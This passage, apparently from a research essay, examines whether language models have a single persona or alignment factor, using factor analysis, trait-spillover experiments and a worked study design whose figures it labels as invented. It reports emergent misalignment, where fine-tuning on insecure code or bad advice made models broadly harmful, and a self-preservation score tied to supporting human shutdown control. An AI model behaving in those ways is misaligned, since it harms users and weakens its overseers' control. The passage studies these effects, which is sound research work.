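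The component also changed with the framing. When the prompt asked about functional analogs, the first component was nearly as large, at 41.3%, but the models' weighted scores under that prompt had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with their scores under the neutral one. A persona would require the same component to dominate in both framings, and finding a dominant component in each doesn't show that it is the same one.

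In a follow-up paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) split the component into two parts, one covering claims of distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and the other covering warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. They wrote a 48-item questionnaire to measure both and gave it to 206 open-weight models, of which 183 gave enough valid answers. The two scales correlated at 0.36, but the correlation fell to 0.03 after they controlled for acquiescence, which they measured using two pairs of items with opposite meanings.

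The formula for a partial correlation explains the drop. If scales A and B each correlate with acquiescence C, the correlation that remains is

[r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC)] / √[(1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²)].

The raw scores on both scales correlated with acquiescence at about 0.6. Since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a shared tendency to agree could account for the whole correlation between the scales. The acquiescence index has only four items, and Plisiecki and colleagues warn that statistical adjustment does not fully remove a bias. Still, this is good evidence that the scales correlated mostly because of a response style, which weakens the case for a single factor of self-description.

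The follow-up also included 67 base models paired with their post-trained versions. After post-training, the warmth score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average change was positive in all 11 organisations. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Much of the warm self-description therefore seems to come from post-training. However, the test format also differed within each pair, because the base models received a plain prompt and could answer only with numbers from the scale.

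The two dimensions did not separate clearly in the base models. This does not necessarily indicate a single underlying character, because the distress scale was much less reliable in those models (0.62, compared with 0.87 after post-training) and a shared response bias could have the same effect.

### Capability and the alignment factor

Some of Petrova and Burden's scenarios test ability as well as character. To resist the user with the subscription business, a model has to notice that each customer loses $90. A more capable model might therefore score higher on many behaviours without being more honest.

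Capability tests also produce a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one stronger than the general factor usually found in human intelligence tests, though they suspected that the similarity of the benchmarks had inflated it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Part of such a factor comes from models improving over time. When Krakauer removed a linear trend in release date from five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

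Petrova and Burden checked for this by correlating their factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The correlation was 0.72 across the 19 models with an index value, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor. If the other five models are similar, removing capability would leave the component with a variance of 0.48 × 22.28, or 10.7. That is still twice the threshold from parallel analysis, which suggests that capability explains a large part of the factor but not all of it.

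With 19 models, however, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.88. At the upper end, the remaining variance would be about 5, slightly below the threshold. Noise in the index would also make capability look less important than it is. A stronger test would regress each of the 37 columns on capability and release date, then repeat the analysis on the residuals.

### Developers and a single judge

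Post-training shared within a company is at least as serious a rival explanation. A developer that invests heavily in safety will probably train its models to protect privacy, admit errors and resist manipulation. The scores would then rise together even if nothing inside a model connected those behaviours. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, and it is hard to dismiss because 85% of the variance lies between providers. Providers also differ in capability, so the two explanations overlap.

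One could test the shared-recipe explanation by subtracting each provider's average from its models' scores and looking for a general factor in what is left. If one remained, the more honest of two models from the same company would also tend to be better at protecting privacy. Changes in a company's training from one model to the next could still explain such a factor. In the questionnaire follow-up, by contrast, model series explained only 16% to 22% of the variance in scores, so a shared recipe is a weaker explanation there.

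All the alignment scores also came from one judge, which introduces method variance that comparing the 37 columns cannot remove. Petrova and Burden found that the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human ratings on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 and 0.72 with two other judge models' scores on about 450. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored, they found almost no bias towards Claude models.

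These checks show that the judge usually recognises a better conversation. They don't show whether it consistently scores some models too high or too low, as it might if it slightly overrated a certain tone. There is some reason for concern, because the judge and the human raters agreed poorly on which specific faults a conversation contained, even when their scores were close. A simple remedy is to score each behaviour with at least two judges and correlate one judge's scores for honesty with another judge's scores for privacy. A preference that only one judge has can't inflate that correlation, although judges trained on similar data may share some preferences.

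Self-preservation was the only behaviour that loaded negatively on the factor, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden conclude that models high on the factor are less self-preserving. But their scoring guide gives a 5 for supporting human control over shutdown, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models supported that control slightly less. With 24 models, the standard error is about 0.2, so neither reading has much support.

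### One strong cause or many overlapping ones

Even if an analyst ruled out capability, shared training and the judge as explanations, a strong general factor would not establish that the models differ in one underlying quantity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection in 1916 against Charles Spearman's claim that a single general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Thomson proposed that each test draws on a large sample of small, independent causes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

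The arithmetic is simple. Suppose there are N independent causes with equal variance, and measure i adds up a random fraction p(i) of them. Its variance is proportional to Np(i). Measures i and j share about Np(i)p(j) causes, so their correlation is

Np(i)p(j) / √[Np(i) × Np(j)] = √p(i) × √p(j).

A single factor with loadings of √p(i) and √p(j) predicts exactly the same correlation. For example, if there are 1,000 causes and each behaviour draws on 540 of them, two behaviours share about 292. Their correlation is 292/540, or 0.54, which is the average that Petrova and Burden found. With 37 such behaviours, the first component would explain about 55% of the variance and α would be 0.978, even though no single cause would matter much.

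For a language model, the small causes might be separate lessons from training, such as questioning a claimed credential or noticing that a series of requests is escalating, and each lesson would help with several behaviours. To produce a positive correlation, the lessons have to affect those behaviours in the same direction. If half of them helped with honesty but harmed privacy, the correlation between honesty and privacy would tend to cancel out.

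Mutualism models, which Han van der Maas and colleagues introduced in 2006, produce a similar result through a different mechanism. Abilities start out unrelated but become correlated because progress in one helps the others grow. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric" general intelligence, a statistical summary of test scores, from "psychological" general intelligence, a cause of those scores. Thomson and the mutualists accept a form of the first but deny the second. The claim that a model has a persona, in the sense needed here, is also a claim about a cause.

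A single correlation table cannot distinguish between the two accounts when both predict the same table. Removing the first component can help a little, because overlaps are unlikely to be perfectly random. If closely related behaviours still correlate afterwards and distant ones do not, narrower causes are probably at work. However, the removal itself tends to make the remaining correlations negative. Krakauer found that the correlations between five benchmarks averaged −0.24 after he removed the first component, and took the mostly negative values as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. With five nearly equal loadings, the removal alone forces an average of about −0.25. The exceptions are more informative, such as the +0.59 correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science. With 37 behaviours, the forced average is only about −0.03, so the alignment data would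 suit this test better.

Narrower tests could provide further evidence because, on Thomson's account, a test of one small skill depends on fewer causes than a broad test. Its correlations with other measures should therefore be weaker, even after correcting for noise, whereas a single strong cause could affect both kinds of test equally. To test mutualism, one could measure the same behaviours at successive checkpoints in the training of many models and see whether the correlations grow from near zero. Changing one behaviour through training and measuring the others would provide the most direct evidence. If the change acts on a single shared cause, all the behaviours should change roughly in proportion to their loadings, but if it acts on one small cause among many, only the few that depend on that cause should change. Mutualism complicates this test because a change in one behaviour could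 gradually spread to the rest.

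## Training in one trait and measuring the others

Correlations among finished models can't show whether their deviations have one cause, but training a model in one trait and measuring the others can help. If one quantity drives a model's caution, modesty and honesty, changing it should change all three by predictable amounts. This test also works on a single model, since the variation comes from the training rather than from differences between models.

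VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, prove what the pattern must be. Suppose that measure i equals λ(i)η plus noise, where η is the factor and λ(i) is the loading. If a treatment raises η by δ and affects the measures in no other way, measure i rises by λ(i)δ. Dividing each effect by its loading then gives the same number for every measure:

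(effect on i)/λ(i) = (effect on j)/λ(j) = δ.

Suppose caution, modesty and honesty have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a single factor. If a treatment acts only through that factor and raises caution by 0.40, the factor has risen by 0.5, so modesty should rise by 0.30 and honesty by 0.20. If honesty clearly doesn't change, the treatment can't be acting only through that factor, however well the factor fits the correlations.

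Training a model in one trait complicates this, because the training may teach that trait directly as well as moving the factor. The trained trait's own change is therefore a poor guide to δ, and the test has to use the other traits. Write S(A→B) for the change in trait B after training in trait A. With one factor,

S(A→B) = λ(B)δ(A), for B other than A.

Every row of the resulting table is then a multiple of every other row, apart from the trained traits themselves.

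Emergent misalignment is an example of such an effect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training is evidence about the Assistant's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a shared cause in one 14-billion-parameter model. Removing a small set of activation directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. But Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that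 whether a model's self-description changes along with its behaviour depends on the training data. They fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets, each of which made it broadly harmful. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose a description of a misaligned AI as resembling themselves in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice never did, although their answers to other self-assessment questions shifted somewhat. Harmful behaviour and self-description therefore did not change in the fixed ratio that a single factor would require.

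### Twenty-four traits and four methods

In the preprint *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, sycophancy, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened each trait in four ways: a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation), eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own answers for showing the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They did not use every method on every model, but ran ten combinations of model and method for each trait, or 240 runs in total.

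After each run, they tested the model on every trait with at least 100 open questions per trait. A judge model discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100. They calculated the spillover score as follows:

1. Convert each judge score s to log odds, ln[(s + 0.5)/(100.5 − s)].
2. Average over the trait's questions, and divide by the standard deviation of that trait's log odds over all answers from the model and its modified versions.
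3. Subtract the same quantity for the unmodified model.

A rise from 50 to 80 points adds 1.37 to the log odds, and a rise from 80 to 95 adds 1.49. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 would make the first rise a spillover of 0.68.

Spillover is a change, so measuring it requires no target distribution. If the target stays fixed, it cancels when one subtracts the residual before training from the residual after it. For the same reason, one can't tell from spillover whether the original model was too cautious.

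The questions could produce false spillover. If a question about power-seeking also measured risk-taking, training in one trait would automatically raise the score on the other. Each question had two reference answers, one expressing the trait strongly and one weakly. Hunter and colleagues scored both answers on every other trait, then rewrote or replaced questions whose answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait. A question could still measure one extra trait, and they acknowledge that the training answers never express a single trait cleanly.

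They also excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the trained trait had moved by less than 0.2 in the intended direction. This is reasonable, since a run that fails to make a model more cooperative can't show what cooperation does to other traits. But the failures were concentrated in a few traits. Sixteen of them involved agreeableness, neuroticism, caring about the user or caring about animals, so the study is less informative about those traits.

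### How predictable the spillover was

Fine-tuning a model on one trait typically changed other traits about a quarter as much as the trained one. Hunter and colleagues tested several ways to predict this spillover, using rank correlations over all pairs of different traits.

| Predictor of fine-tuning spillover | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models in the same trait | 0.71 |
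| A system prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning in other traits, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning in the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data, same model | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | about 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts of their own changes | 0.24 |
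| The effect in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Correlations between traits in people predicted the effects of training for some pairs of traits but not others. In people, honesty and humility go with low narcissism. Training in honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but training in narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, not the predicted 0.60.

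The agreement between models (0.71) is weaker evidence for a common psychology than it may seem, because all three models learned from the same sample answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of these, so the models could have picked up some of its character along with the intended trait. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers from three different models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers for two of the three models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. The correlation for the third was no better than chance.

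### Subtracting drift

Some changes appeared whichever trait the training targeted. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and it is the method variance of an intervention. Just as an answer format can push every topic in one direction, fine-tuning can push a trait in one direction whatever the lesson. Spillover is then the sum of drift in trait B and an effect specific to the trained trait:

S(A→B) = d(B) + x(A→B).

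The estimate of d(B) for one run is the average change in B over all the other runs except the one that trained B. Suppose that training in caution, modesty and thrift raises claims of sentience by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The drift estimate for the caution run is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75, which leaves 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 as the effect of training in caution.

Drift alone predicted fine-tuning spillover as well as a system prompt for the right trait did, with a correlation of 0.58. The other correlations in the table also include any drift that the two sets of results share. Hunter and colleagues removed each method's average before their factor analysis, but not before calculating these correlations. Removing it would probably lower the 0.71 and 0.58, as removing a shared mean did for Zhou and colleagues, though it is hard to say by how much.

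Subtracting drift can reverse a conclusion. Averaged over the three models, training in cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered caring about the user by 0.52. But Qwen3.5-9B's drift on the same two traits was +0.56 and −0.99. If the other models drifted by similar amounts, the cooperation training itself would have raised compliance by only 0.28, and it would have raised caring by 0.47 instead of lowering it. The raw changes still matter to anyone who deploys the fine-tuned model, but they don't show that cooperation and callousness are linked inside it.

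To see how much drift comes from fine-tuning itself, Hunter and colleagues also trained three copies of each model on data designed to elicit no particular trait. For Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training raised sentience claims by 0.15, compared with a drift of 0.72 under trait training, and reduced caring by 0.34, compared with 0.99. So for these traits, most of the drift seems to come from something that the trait datasets share and the neutral ones lack, possibly the forceful tone of answers written to display a trait.

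Qwen3.5-9B also drifted towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and tuned versions. Both quantities subtract the tuned model's starting score, so a general shift towards the middle of the scale would produce some correlation. Controlling for the starting score reduced the correlation to 0.72, which still suggests that fine-tuning on almost any trait partly undoes post-training.

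The subtraction has a cost. If a common factor exists as well as drift, the average over runs is λ(B)δ̄ + d(B), where δ̄ is the average movement of the factor. Subtracting it leaves λ(B)[δ(A) − δ̄], so if every lesson moves the factor equally, nothing remains to detect. A better design would train each trait in both directions and take

[S(A high→B) − S(A low→B)]/2.

This cancels any drift common to the two runs and keeps the changes that reverse when the direction of training is reversed, just as combining forward- and reverse-worded questions cancels response bias. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models toward low levels of seven traits, so their data would already support a small version of this test.

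### One persona or several causes

On a simple persona account, strengthening the same trait in the same model should have much the same side effects whatever the training method. But the side effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42, and noise is unlikely to explain all of the shortfall from 1. The fine-tuning results correlated at 0.69 on average across the three models, so their reliability should be at least about 0.69. Similar reasoning from the 0.63 correlation between models under reinforcement learning gives a reliability of at least about 0.56. Correcting for noise therefore raises the correlation between the two methods to at most roughly 0.42/√(0.69 × 0.56) = 0.68.

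Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive, because it doesn't explain why the training method matters. A defender could reply that the methods give the model different evidence about the character, since fine-tuning shows it 50 answers written mostly by Claude, while reinforcement learning rewards answers it wrote itself. That is fair, but it makes the account hard to test unless someone can predict how the side effects will differ. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were no more clearly successful when it was given a theory, including the persona account, than when it used its own intuition.

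The factor analysis also suggests that several quantities, rather than one, lie behind the traits. Hunter and colleagues treated each modified version of a model as a respondent, with 73 to 89 versions per model and 19 traits. Three factors explained about half of the variance. The first groups narcissism with claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking, the second contrasts agreeableness and care with punitiveness, and the third groups honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The factors were very similar in all three models, though this may be partly because the models shared training answers and a judge. The exact number of factors is less certain, because many of the "respondents" are the same model pushed towards the same trait by different methods, and parallel analysis of the high-direction fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two factors.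 Finding three factors doesn't rule out a persona, since a character can have several independent traits.

The evidence is more favourable for the narrower claim that one trait spreads across topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe medical advice and then asked them about home repairs. After a transformation that stretches rates near 0% and 100%, the rate of unsafe advice on repairs rose linearly with the rate on medicine, along nearly the same line for all five models. However, the slope depended on which layers were trained. It was 0.63 for the first three layers alone and 0.37 for the last three alone. Training probably teaches both a general willingness to give unsafe advice and something specific to medicine, and later layers may learn more of the specific part. Comparing two topics absent from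 the training, such as repairs and cooking, would be a cleaner test, because their ratio should stay fixed if only the general part reaches them. For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1 for both sets of layers, as expected if the trait is general.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence that behaviours spread across framings. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts. A behaviour stayed closer to its training prompt when that prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default (r = 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other). They take this as support for a default persona that all contexts share. Ordinary generalisation between similar prompts could produce the same correlation, but they also trained models to imitate the default persona under one prompt before teaching the behaviour there.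 The behaviour then spread more widely than when the models had first learned to imitate a different persona under that prompt.

### The Assistant Axis

If a persona exists, it should also leave some trace in a network's activations. To find one, Lu and colleagues averaged each model's activations while it answered questions in each of their character roles and as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary Assistant minus the average over the roles. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end made models less likely to produce harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Pushing the other way made them more likely to claim a human life or a new name. (Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for movement along the axis during a conversation, which is different from the drift caused by training.)

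The axis also affects pre-trained models. Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base versions as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing towards the Assistant end produced continuations with more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. This direction is therefore already associated with helpful, professional people in base models, though that doesn't mean the models produce such people by default.

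Other results suggest caution about treating the axis as the persona itself. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the Assistant direction in high-resource languages has an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the English direction, compared with 0.71 in low-resource languages. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only for measurement, and subtracts the movement along the axis that a change would cause just by overlapping with it.

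Drift also appears in activations. In an earlier version of their study, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning a base model on each of 24 traits shifted its activations. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, even for opposite traits, because a shared component made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed this component, the shifts for traits with opposite behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. Only one of the six behavioural factors in that version reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

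Even a perfectly stable axis would not by itself explain residuals from a target. For small movements, a model's trait score in context c is roughly

s(c) = g(c)[a(c) − a*(c)],

where a(c) is the model's position on the axis, g(c) is the change in score per unit of movement, and a*(c) is the position at which its answers would match the target. Activations reveal a(c), and steering gives an estimate of g(c). But a*(c) depends on the coin, census or survey that supplies the target. A model could sit at the same point in every context and lean towards caution about savings but away from it about surgery, if g(c) or a*(c) differed between the two.

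Even if steering along an axis changes a model's answers, the axis may not produce the unsteered model's deviations. To test whether it does, one could hold the model's position on the axis fixed and measure the residuals again in contexts that share neither topic nor framing. If their covariance fell much more than after equally large changes along random directions, the axis would account for part of the common factor. Lu and colleagues have a suitable method, which stops activations from moving too far from the Assistant end. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests, but nobody seems to have measured residuals from a known distribution while applying it.

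## A complete design, worked through with numbers

Training experiments show whether changing one trait also changes another, but they alter the model. An analyst who wants to know whether base models already lean one way across topics and framings has to measure them without further training. The example below follows such a study from plan to result, with caution as the trait. Its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real findings appear with their source.

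### The plan

The study covers 25 base models, 12 topics and 4 framings. The analyst takes these steps in order:

1. Decide which answer to each question counts as cautious. Write down the main statistic, the test and the rule for discarding uninformative contexts before querying any model.
2. Choose 12 topics with little in common, such as savings, surgery and food safety. For each, find two survey questions with two options, one where 60% of people gave the cautious answer and one where 40% did, so that shrinkage towards uniform answers cancels out.
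3. Choose four framings that differ in form and in scoring: a choice between two labelled options, a letter of advice, a story in another language and the transcript of a conversation. A program reads the labelled choices, people classify the letters, and two judge models from different developers classify the stories and the transcripts.
4. Put every topic into every framing, which gives 48 contexts.
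5. Within each context, swap the order of the options, and the labels where there are any, then average over the versions.
6. Draw two separate sets of 100 answers from each model in each context.
7. Estimate the variance components, test the common factor, and report every component and label bias, whatever the result.

The first step matters because an analyst who can choose prompts and models afterwards can often reach the conclusion they want. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data. Changing the model or prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses, and deliberately choosing them could reverse the sign of 68% of the significant effects.

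A survey target strictly applies only to the survey's own format, since people might decide differently in a letter than on a form. Any such difference would affect a single model's mean lean but not the covariances across models.

### From covariances to components

Covariances between probabilities are small, so the figures below are in units of 0.0001. In these units, a variance of 25 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05, or five percentage points.

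For each pair of contexts, the analyst calculates the covariance of the scores across the 25 models, then averages the results over all pairs of the same type. Within a single context, the analyst uses the covariance between scores from the first and second sets of answers.

| What the two sets of answers share | Number of pairs | Average covariance | Components included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and framing | 48 | 25 | Common factor, topic, framing, specific |
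| Framing only | 264 | 14 | Common factor, framing |
| Topic only | 72 | 10 | Common factor, topic |
| Neither | 792 | 4 | Common factor |

By the covariance rules for crossed designs, the last line gives the common factor directly, and subtraction gives the rest:

- common factor = 4
- topic = 10 − 4 = 6
- framing = 14 − 4 = 10
- specific = 25 − 4 − 6 − 10 = 5

A typical model therefore leans about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.0004) away from the average model in every context. A particular framing typically shifts it by about 3.2 points. The specific component covers stable reactions to one combination of topic and framing, such as being unusually cautious about surgery only in letters.

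As with the word ratings, separating the specific component from noise requires a second set of answers, which must be newly generated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same queries to judge models three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies, because an intermediate service had stored the first reply. Anand caught the problem by logging an identifier for each response. In the invented study, copies would have the same noise in both sets, which would raise the covariance within a context from 25 to 50 and make the specific component appear to be 30 instead of 5.

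In real data, the estimate of a small component can be negative by chance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, followed the standard convention of setting negative estimates to zero before calculating its reliability coefficients. For the common factor, reporting the negative estimate is better. If several studies replaced negative estimates with zero, the average of their results would suggest a common factor even if none existed.

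### Removing method variance before noise

With 100 answers and probabilities near 0.5, sampling noise has a variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025, or 25 in units of 0.0001. The scores from one set of answers therefore have a total variance of 50, half of which is noise, so their reliability is 0.5. Correcting a correlation between two such sets of scores for attenuation means dividing it by 0.5.

| What the two contexts share | Covariance | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise |
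|---|---|---|---|
| Framing only | 14 | 14/50 = 0.28 | 14/25 = 0.56 |
| Neither | 4 | 4/50 = 0.08 | 4/25 = 0.16 |

An analyst who used only one framing would see only the first line, a correlation of 0.28. The common factor contributes 0.08 of this and the shared framing 0.20, but the analyst could not separate the two. Correcting for the noise that weakened the correlation doubles both parts, giving a total of 0.56, of which 0.40 comes from the framing. The analyst could then mistake the 0.56 for good evidence of a persona.

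As with response bias, the correction removes only noise, not each model's consistent response to the format. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that judges can be perfectly reliable and still biased.

The analyst should therefore remove the method variance first. This is easiest to do with covariances, which noise doesn't change on average, converting to a correlation only at the end. Dividing the common factor's variance by the noise-free variance of a score gives 4/25 = 0.16, compared with the 0.56 that the other order produced.

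The right divisor depends on the question. A correlation of 0.16 describes two single contexts, such as savings in a letter and surgery in a story. To measure how caution about savings relates to caution about surgery across framings, researchers would average each topic over many framings. This removes the framing and specific effects, and the expected correlation becomes 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40. Both figures are correct, and researchers should state which one they are reporting.

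### How many models

Calculations of sample size for a correlation usually begin, as in StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

In a sample of N models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3), whatever the true correlation. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to reach the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, the analyst needs

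N = [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]² + 3.

For a true correlation of 0.2, z is 0.203 and the required N is about 194. Few studies of language models have samples that large, and small samples are common in other fields too. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found that around 83% of 399 brain-association studies that collected their own data were too small to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably.

For a single pair of contexts in the invented study, it would take about 98 models to detect the correlation of 0.28 between contexts with the same framing, and about 1,224 to detect the correlation of 0.08 between contexts that share neither topic nor framing. A small study is therefore much more likely to detect the first correlation, which comes mostly from the format, than the second, which is the one that matters for a persona.

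The crossed design averages 792 covariances between contexts that share neither topic nor framing, rather than relying on a single pair. With 25 models and both sets of answers combined, this average has an expected value of 4 and a standard error of about 2.2.

To test for the common factor, the analyst simulates many data sets with the estimated topic, framing and specific effects and the same amount of noise, but no common factor. If the effects are normally distributed, about 5% of these data sets will give an estimate above 1.9. In the real study, where the common factor is present, the estimate would exceed 1.9 about 83% of the time. So 25 independent models are probably enough to detect this common factor, but not to measure its size precisely.

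### Where extra effort helps

The analyst can also predict how much a larger study would gain. With T topics and F framings, the variance between models in their average score over all contexts is

σ²(g) + σ²(a)/T + σ²(b)/F + [σ²(e) + noise]/(TF),

where g is the common factor, a the topic effect, b the framing effect and e the specific effect. Two sets of 100 answers reduce the noise in each context to 12.5. For 12 topics and 4 framings, the sum is 4 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.4 = 7.4, so the common factor accounts for 54% of the differences between the models' averages. Each change in the table below doubles the total number of answers.

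| Design | Common factor's share of the variance in model averages | Approximate chance of detecting the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 25 models, 12 topics, 4 framings, 200 answers per context | 54% | 83% |
| 400 answers per context | 55% | 85% |
| 24 topics | 58% | 88% |
| 8 framings | 67% | 98% |
| 50 models | 54% | 97% |

Adding framings helps most because framing effects are the largest source of error and the study has only four framings to average over. Adding models makes the estimated variance of the common factor more precise but doesn't improve the measurement of any one model. Adding topics would matter more if the study had only two or three, or if the models' views differed greatly between topics.

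Collecting more answers per context helps when noise is large compared with the real differences, as it is when biases are small and contexts are few. But the noise in a model's average depends only on the total number of answers, so spreading the same number over more contexts doesn't increase it. Halving the answers per context and doubling the number of framings raises the common factor's share from 54% to 66% with the same number of queries. Most of the effort and expense goes into writing eight framings that differ enough and paying people to read the letters.

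With only one framing, the share could not exceed 4/(4 + 10), or 29%, no matter how many topics the study included. Anand derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks scored by a single judge model, where adding questions cannot remove the judge's preference for particular systems. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat replies, the ceiling on reliability was 0.60 when the judge came from a mixed panel of nine and 0.80 when it came from six current models.

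Having the judge compare two replies instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling much further, to 0.986, although a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply appeared first. An analyst testing for a persona has less freedom to change the task. Keeping only the framings that hardly affect the answers would make the estimate more precise, but the result would apply only to those framings.

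Messing provides evidence that repeating queries is often a poor use of money. For a safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spreading the same number of queries over more questions and wordings.

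These results depend on the components, which differ between studies. In Messing's safety data, the wording of the prompt had almost no overall effect, but the choice of judge had a large one. Messing therefore recommends running a small crossed pilot and then doing a calculation like the one above. A pilot for the invented study might use eight models, four topics and three framings. It would estimate the common factor very badly, but it would show whether more of the budget should go to framing effects or to noise.

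### Similar prompts

All of these calculations count 12 topics as 12 independent pieces of evidence. If prompts come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster correlate at ρ, then n prompts are worth only

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates. The 12 topics in the earlier case are really four subjects with three versions each. A correlation of 0.8 between versions would make them equivalent to 12/2.6, or about 4.6, independent topics.

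The loss can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Results within a rule correlated at about 0.90, so the 45 questions carried little more information than one. When the study counted each rule as one observation, none of the differences between the closest pairs of leading models was significant.

The simplest solution is to average similar prompts into one score first. A hierarchical model is more flexible because it estimates differences both between and within clusters of prompts. It is especially useful when nobody knows in advance which prompts belong together.

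Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. It groups prompts by the similarity of their text, gives each group its own success rate and treats the number of groups as unknown. They found that the usual methods overestimated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Prompts with different wording can still produce the same bias, so the analyst should also check whether residuals cluster in ways that the wording would not suggest.

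### Related models and judges

Errors are also correlated between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture.

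Kim and colleagues also measured residuals by subtracting human ratings from models' ratings of how well a résumé suited a job. Across résumés, the residuals of two models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation probably comes from errors in the human ratings, which affect every model's residuals.

Correlations across models are difficult because models in the same family resemble each other more than they resemble other models. The formula for the effective number of models still works with two columns of scores if ρ is the product of the two columns' within-family correlations.

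If the 25 models come from five developers, five from each, and the within-family correlation is 0.5 in both columns, then ρ is 0.25 and the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The 25 models are then equivalent to 12 or 13 independent ones, and the threshold for significance rises from 0.40 to about 0.56. With a within-family correlation of 0.85, close to the share of variance between providers in Petrova and Burden's alignment scores, they would be equivalent to only about six.

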